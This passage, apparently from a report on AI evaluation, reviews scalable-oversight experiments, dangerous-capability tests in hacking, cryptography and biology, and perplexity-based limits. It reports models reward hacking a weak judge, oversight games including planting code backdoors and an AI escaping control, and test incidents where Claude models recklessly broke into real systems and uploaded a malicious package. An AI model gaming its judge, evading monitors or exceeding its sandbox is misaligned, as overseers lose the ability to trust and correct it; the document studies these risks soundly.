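To support the first argument, researchers would have to show a model's ratings rising while its real performance falls. To support the second, they could train a model on the judgements of a supervisor who makes mistakes, and show that it does well even where the supervisor was wrong. Both experiments need someone who knows the right answers, and on tasks beyond every person, nobody does. (Consistency checks don't need the answers, but they miss errors that a model makes every time.)

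As a substitute, researchers have a weaker person or model supervise a stronger model on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the supervisor doesn't. Most of these experiments measure whether answers are correct, which is not quite the same as whether the model is honest, because a model can get a question wrong out of ignorance without lying.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a version called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another. The less able group tries to get reliable work from the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would then check it.

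Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified trial with exam questions from MMLU. People working alone got 57% right, and the model got 66% at best. People who could question the model got 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. But they were often sure of wrong answers. On 84 of the 100 questions, their combined answer had the highest possible confidence, but only 81% of those answers were right.

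The results came from four people, after the team excluded a fifth who scored 84% without the model. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which supervisors of a superhuman system would not. Nobody could repeat the trial on MMLU with a leading model, because these models now score about as high as experts are estimated to. Sandwiching requires tasks on which some people still beat the model, and there are fewer of those every year.

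### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, replaced the less able people with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers for comparison. Their measure was

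share of gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 75% after training on the small model's labels, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 90%, the share recovered is 15/30, or half. The share would be zero if the large model only reproduced the small model's answers.

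On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. A training method that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, which is the closest to judging conduct of the tasks Burns and colleagues tried.

Later work has been mixed. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that the strong model learned to copy the weak model's mistakes, so the weak model's accuracy limited the strong model's. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that strong models trained on weak models' labels still perform worse than those trained on correct answers, and that wrong labels do far more damage when the new questions differ from the training questions.

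*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) has the experiment most relevant to whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they cannot. It trained models to predict people's preferences in one domain and tested them in another. This separates the loss caused by weak supervision from the loss caused by changing domains, which occurs even when all the training labels are correct. With one training method, weak supervision reduced accuracy by only 0.23 points, compared with 1.05 to 2.83 points for three others. Much of the remaining loss came from the change of domain. Even flawless supervision on the checkable tasks would therefore not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

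### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge decides which is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

In theory, if the debate can be long enough and both sides argue as well as possible, a judge who can only solve problems that a computer solves quickly can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. Real debaters may not have learned to argue as well as the theory assumes, so the result may not mean that people could supervise models on all such problems, a conclusion that *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls "tempting". The paper argues that research on supervision should centre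 on learning.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, using weaker models as judges. They compared it with consultancy, in which a single model argued for an answer and the judge could question it. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on all nine sets. Consultancy is easy to outperform, however, because the experimenters made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

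A judge who answers alone is a harder baseline for debate to beat. Debate did better than this baseline when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but it helped little or not at all when everyone had the same information. That is discouraging, since people supervising a superhuman system would often have the same documents as the system but understand them less well.

In another version, the consultant chose which answer to defend. The judge was equally likely to believe the consultant whether its choice was right or wrong. Asking a system to justify its own answer therefore seems a poor way for a weaker judge to find the system's mistakes.

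### How supervision fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful supervision depends on the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model it supervises. They had models of different strengths play four games, each between a supervisor and a model trying to defeat it. They gave each model an Elo rating for each role in each game, and compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies.

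They then estimated what would happen if the stronger system were 400 points ahead in general rating, enough to win about 91% of such votes. The estimates allow supervision in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. Every stage has to work, so if four stages each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed together only 66% of the time. The table gives the estimates for the best number of stages.

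| Game | The supervisor's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a party game | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has deliberately put in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed at random would get 50%. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win. The success rates fall further for stronger systems.

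These four percentages are much less certain than they look, though the downward trend is more believable. In the code game, even the strongest models won barely more than half their matches against the weakest supervisors, so the 10% estimate must come from extending the fitted lines well beyond the matches played. Stronger models did better in that game only because more of their faults worked, not because they were better at getting working faults past the supervisor. The experimenters also told the models to misbehave, and such models may not resemble a system that misbehaves by itself.

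### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In debate, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the model that proposed the solution.

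The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. A score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions rose by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

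In the other two pairs, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. A larger gap can make supervision harder overall while also giving a critic more to contribute, so these results need not conflict with the trend Engels and colleagues found. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

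They suggest checking whether a critic spots errors better than the judge does, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims, before relying on it. This is sensible where an answer key exists. But on questions that nobody can mark, evaluators couldn't directly measure whether the critic was better than the judge. They would have to assume that its advantage on easier questions carried over.

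### When the judge's approval becomes the goal

A judge that does well in a single test may do badly once a model has trained for a long time to win its approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about the strength of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each solution earned a reward. The researchers had the correct answers but didn't use them in this training.

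Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This result supports the first argument, though it concerns correctness in mathematics and not honesty in general.

Training with a critic largely prevented the decline in accuracy. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model rewarded according to the correct answers, so the critic made up about 45% of the difference between the last two. The steadier accuracy probably matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

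The team also had to impose limits of up to 150 words on critiques, because in early runs without a limit the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. If so, developers have to test the debate itself before they can trust its verdicts, which again requires questions with known answers.

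### People and models make different judges

Most of these experiments use weak models in place of people, because models are cheap and can judge thousands of debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both people and weak models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The 507 human participants were not experts, and about half started with a false belief about the topic.

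The table shows how often judges chose the true claim before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

When people questioned a single adviser instead, their accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate seems to have helped people, but the 16-point gain may overstate how much. The human judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely made everyone unsure would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which isn't clearly better than guessing. The evidence is stronger when Carro and colleagues add a second group that also read debates, which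 brings the combined accuracy to 61.3%.

That is still far too low for a safety decision. Combining several people's votes and giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy to 65.3%. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85% confidence raised it to 75% but discarded nearly three-quarters of the judgements.

Most of the models already knew the right answer to most questions, so their results can't be compared directly with the people's. Carro and colleagues therefore also gave models false beliefs about half the time, to make them more like the human judges. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly but had little effect on GPT-5.2, so a result from one weak model may not apply to another, let alone to people.

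None of these experiments tested leading specialists judging work beyond their own ability, which is the case that matters most for superhuman systems. Specialists might be better at checking a critic's claims than the members of the public whom Carro and colleagues recruited, but they might also be more reluctant to give up a wrong belief.

### The same gap at a different level

The main weakness of all this work is that it reproduces the gap between supervisor and system, but not the system's superhuman ability. When GPT-2 supervises GPT-4, both are working on questions that people can answer. Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-4's training data contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, so good performance may have been unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman system's training data might contain no such examples of its best abilities. Burns and colleagues also warn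 that future systems may be much better at imitating people's judgements, including their mistakes, than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

The best reply is that researchers need known answers to measure how often a judge is wrong or whether a new method helps, and no other setting has them. Cotra adds that if a method works in many subjects and for people of many ability levels, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. That argument is reasonable for a small step, but it gives much less support for supervising a system far ahead of everyone, where the results of Engels and colleagues suggest that supervision is less likely to succeed.

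Researchers can test part of Cotra's assumption by making both models stronger while keeping the gap between them the same. The lines fitted by Engels and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the task. Extra ability helped the supervisor more than the attacker in three of the four games, but in the code game it helped the attacker more, so there the same gap should become more dangerous as both models improve. If a method worked less well at each higher level, that would be a strong reason not to rely on it beyond human level.

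Leading companies don't seem to depend on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of one using them in production. These companies could instead monitor their systems in use, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that recent models are becoming harder to monitor in many respects.

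For now, failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. A method that can't help people find errors on questions with known answers is unlikely to do better on harder questions whose answers are unknown. A method that succeeds has passed a necessary test, but its success rate shouldn't be quoted as the chance of catching a superhuman system. Failures with model judges should also be interpreted with some caution, since Carro and colleagues found that debates could help people while making a weak model a worse judge.

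## Hacking, cryptography and biological weapons: safety tests above expert level

Evaluators can test some dangerous abilities without judging a system's reasoning. They can see whether a model takes control of a computer network, and cryptographers can check whether an attack on a code works. Like unsolved mathematical problems, these tests can go beyond what experts can do. But a success may itself be dangerous, so it is worth knowing when an expert-level test would be enough, which depends largely on where companies have set their capability thresholds for stronger safeguards.

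### Which thresholds go beyond existing expertise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and the Critical threshold if it could introduce "unprecedented new pathways". Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for non-novel weapons and a higher one for novel weapons.

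| Threshold | What a model could do | Do some experts already have this ability? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Make existing routes to severe harm easier | Yes |
| Anthropic, lower | Help people make known kinds of weapon | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open new routes to severe harm | Mostly no |
| Anthropic, higher | Help people make new kinds of weapon | No |

Expert-level tests are enough to check for OpenAI's High level or Anthropic's lower threshold, because evaluators need to know whether a model gives less skilled people abilities that specialists already have. Specialists can write the questions and mark the answers. The Critical level and Anthropic's higher threshold require tests above expert level, since nobody can write an answer key for a weapon that hasn't been invented.

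The division is less clear for hacking. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Teams of skilled human hackers have done the second, so a model could qualify without being superhuman. Evaluators still need a target with no known solution, because following somebody else's plan doesn't show that a model can devise its own.

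OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the High level before releasing it. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. Tests for the Critical level therefore have to start before a model is finished.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for hacking in its upcoming Astra model, and stepped up its testing of safeguards before it had a firm answer. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level. Stepping up the testing first was sensible, because when tests can't put an upper bound on a model's ability, the cautious course is to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

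In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that someone has already identified. This limit is awkward because the framework defines one of its levels by unprecedented harm. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, although AI is already more persuasive than experts in text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* adds that the document doesn't describe the capability tests in detail. Some of this may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August.

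### A network with no planted way in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. Until recently, experts built a sequence of weaknesses into each range, so there was always an intended solution. One such range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

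AISI then built Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The work took five months. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

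AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, gave them a goal and left them to work without human help or internet access.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
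| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference between 74% and 100% hardly matters to an attacker who can try again for $168.

To pass Zero Energy, a model has to find something the designers and reviewers missed, whereas on a range with a planted route it has to find and follow an attack that people have already worked out. AISI reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do on its earlier ranges.

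Failure on such a range, like failure on an unsolved mathematical problem, is harder to interpret. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models' success made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative, though AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a bigger budget or different prompts.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would. The results are good evidence of what these models can do from that position, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

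Another limitation is that Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, and in that time a good team might have noticed the failed experiments and shut the attacker out. AISI didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other ways the range differed from a real company. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, lacked recent security updates, and ran without one of Windows' built-in protections because of a technical conflict. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder, since a large company with old equipment and careless staff has more weak points.

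There was no human baseline either. Thesis9 points out that the five months some news reports compared with the model's five hours were the time people spent building the network, not breaking into it. A good human team might also have succeeded, so the result doesn't establish that the models are superhuman at hacking, but OpenAI's Critical level doesn't require that. AISI concluded that the results support the Critical rating, especially the part about carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given a general goal.

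Zero Energy was already too easy to separate the two Astra models by success rate the first time it was used. Time and cost still separate them, as the number of moves did on ARC-AGI-3. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more than the range required. Finding their upper limit would take a harder test.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one set of tasks that the model could not complete. In these tasks, called FrontierCyber, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

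| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite tasks leave room to measure better models. But both models did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't match what is difficult for a model. NIST found a similar mismatch in GPQA Diamond. Evaluators should therefore be careful about treating the score of zero on Elite tasks as a limit on what GPT-6 Astra could do to other well-defended systems.

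### HAWK: when the test is also the discovery

A digital signature lets a computer check, for example, that a software update really comes from the company named on it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding it took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

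Halving the key strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half, because cryptographers measure strength in bits and each extra bit doubles the work. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would reduce the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

Nobody could have written this as an exam question, because nobody knew the weakness existed. The result is convincing because the model can't have memorised the answer and other cryptographers can check it. But evaluators can only find out whether a model has this ability by having it discover a new attack, which somebody might misuse.

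Fortunately, nobody had deployed HAWK, so withdrawing it put no one's messages or money at risk. The same result for a widely used scheme would have been an emergency. Once an attack is published, evaluators can't use it to test later models fairly, and the same is true of a published proof.

HAWK's two years of review allow only a rough comparison between the model and people, because the reviewers may not have worked on it full-time and some may have spent only a few days on it. The model also had a researcher's help. The HAWK result is strong evidence that an expert with this model could find something that earlier reviewers had missed, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other schemes.

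Evaluators could reduce the danger by testing models on weakened cryptographic schemes, such as ones with shorter keys. Cryptographers have long used such schemes to track their own progress, and the published records would provide a human baseline. If a model went well past those records, evaluators would have a warning without the model having broken anything in use. The method wouldn't be completely safe, because a new technique that breaks a weakened scheme may also break the full version.

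### Weapons that nobody can safely test

In biology, evaluators can't confirm the most dangerous kind of success, a newly designed weapon that works, because someone would have to make the weapon and show that it caused harm. That would create the danger evaluators want to prevent, and international law bans developing biological weapons.

Experts could judge a design on paper instead, but they might dismiss one that would work or be impressed by one that wouldn't, which is Manheim's problem again. Evaluators therefore have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of harmless research that calls for similar skills. A model that makes discoveries in harmless biology is a reason for concern, but nobody can say exactly how good it would have to be before it could help an expert make a new weapon.

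The lower threshold is much easier to study, because evaluators can measure whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that specialists already know how to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with 153 novices, who attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. About 5% of those with AI completed the whole set, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

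These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Across the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

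The models in the trial are also old now. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold. And a trial with novices can't show whether a model would help a leading specialist do something no specialist has done.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

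Hacking tests give some reason to share that doubt. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year, and the first Astra models it tried completed the range it had expected to last. But AISI had a harder range ready, so it could measure the jump afterwards. OpenAI also flagged Astra as possibly Critical before releasing it. Tests may therefore detect a jump in time to affect a release, even if they can't predict it.

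Biology has no safe counterpart to Zero Energy, so a similar jump would be easier to miss. This is a reason to also track general measures of capability, such as perplexity, which don't depend on anyone identifying the danger first. A sharp improvement could at least prompt evaluators to look more closely.

### Does testing create the danger?

The best evidence that these tests are themselves dangerous is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued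 their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports similar accidents over the summer, in which models from Google, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most of these cases, including Anthropic's, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

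That detail weakens the objection as an argument against tests above expert level in particular. The accidents came from poor isolation, and most of them could also have happened in a badly isolated test at beginner level. But a more capable model can do more harm when isolation fails, and may be able to escape from a setup that would have held a weaker one. Zero Energy contained a configuration error despite careful design and outside review, but the error harmed no one because the range had no internet access.

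In cryptography, the weaknesses a test finds can be more dangerous than the test itself. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it didn't announce a pause.

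The case for the agency's request is that a weakness known only to a few people can't do much harm until it leaks, and a pause would mean fewer such secrets to protect. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against the request in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She wants careful disclosure, but says nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

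Goldwasser's point also applies to hacking. AISI found earlier in 2026 that the gap between the best downloadable models and the leading ones had shrunk since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. AISI warned that this might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. If it does, criminals could be running something like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers within a year, without the safeguards. A government that hadn't tested the original would have lost that time to prepare.

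Not knowing also puts defenders at a disadvantage. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that AI progress had changed the risks for all organisations. Without the test, it would have had to make that case from weaker evidence or wait for a real attack. Similarly, Anthropic looked for weaknesses in HAWK and published what it found, so HAWK's designers could withdraw it before anyone relied on it.

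Evaluators can keep many of these benefits while reducing the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models in isolated environments during research. Someone other than the people who built the environment should check that it is cut off from the internet, since configuration errors caused Anthropic's accidents. Monitoring the model during the test also helps, but OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin.

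Isolating a test does little to contain dangerous findings, because the evaluators still learn them. Restricting publication is more useful. A company can first tell the people who maintain an affected system, and publish only the fact that an attack exists until they have fixed it. But outsiders then can't check the claim, so the company could exaggerate or play down what its model did. Giving a small panel of independent experts access to the full result would solve much of this problem.

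The case for testing beyond expert level is strong for hacking, because evaluators can confine a successful attack to a simulated network. It is fairly strong for cryptography, as long as evaluators choose targets that nobody yet depends on, and much weaker for new biological weapons. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, while a vaccine usually takes months or years, so evaluators in biology have good reason to test only harmless research and accept a less certain answer about what a model can do.

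## Perplexity and capability indices: measures without a human reference point

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, so nobody has to write questions or grade answers. It could warn evaluators of jumps in ability that they can't safely test for directly.

### Average surprise

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for doing well at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Perplexity measures only the result of pretraining.

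Testers take text that the model hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × (sum of log p)

perplexity = exp(loss)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 50%, 50%, 25% and 100%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 0. The loss is their average, 0.69, and the perplexity is e raised to that power, which is 2. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between two equally likely options. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

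Perplexity tests take their correct answers from the text itself, so the tester doesn't need to know more than the model. The writers' skill doesn't limit the score either. Someone can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model given only "8,633 =" has to factorise the number to predict the rest.

In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models at predicting the next token, the skill that perplexity measures, and people did worse than even small models of the time. Those models were weak at most other tasks. People rarely practise predicting the next token, while models spend all of pretraining on it, so outperforming people at it was not a sign of general ability.

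Perplexity is limited by the unpredictability of text rather than by human performance. Even a perfect model couldn't predict with certainty which name a programmer will choose for a variable, so perplexity has a floor, though nobody knows where it is. As models approach the floor, their scores will bunch together, as they do on a saturated benchmark.

### What OpenAI published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most modern AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression because a program that predicts which tokens are likely can give them shorter codes.

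OpenAI has tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 on, the company has tested its models on its own code, which it keeps out of training. The losses below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from those losses, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

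| Model or forecast | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small for models so far apart. Much of any program, such as its closing brackets, is easy to predict, so the later gains probably come from the few tokens that require working out what the code is meant to do.

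The link with mathematics is weaker evidence than the table may suggest. It is based on one company's models, and Pachocki drew the link after the results were known. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore a reasonable guess that something important will happen, but it gives evaluators little idea what to test for.

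The published curve is also very uneven. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again for an unreleased model. Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

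The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method produced the curve's shape. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them can raise a model's loss even if the model is no worse. This might have hidden some of the progress after GPT-4. Testers can avoid the problem by dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of the number of tokens.

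Ord also objects that newer models train more on code, which would inflate their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that this matters little for models that anyone can download. Their scores on code, web pages and a mixture of other text were strongly correlated. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's curve, though Ivanov couldn't test OpenAI's models.

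### Limits that companies would agree not to cross

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in an essay on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their essay also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. The Rupture Brief points out that the essay named no outside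 body to verify that companies keep to the limits.

Perplexity doesn't fit this second proposal well. Models passed people at predicting text years ago, so the gap between a model's loss and a person's can't show how far the model exceeds people at research or hacking. Someone would have to choose a number such as 0.70 and justify it with other tests.

A better argument for connecting loss with monitoring concerns models' written reasoning. Companies often check a model by reading this reasoning, which works only if the model needs to write it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. If so, each fall in loss makes one of the main monitoring methods less useful, and a company approaching a limit has a specific reason to test whether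 its monitors still work.

### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

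One limitation of perplexity is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
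| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Lower loss seems to help, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, but o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss.

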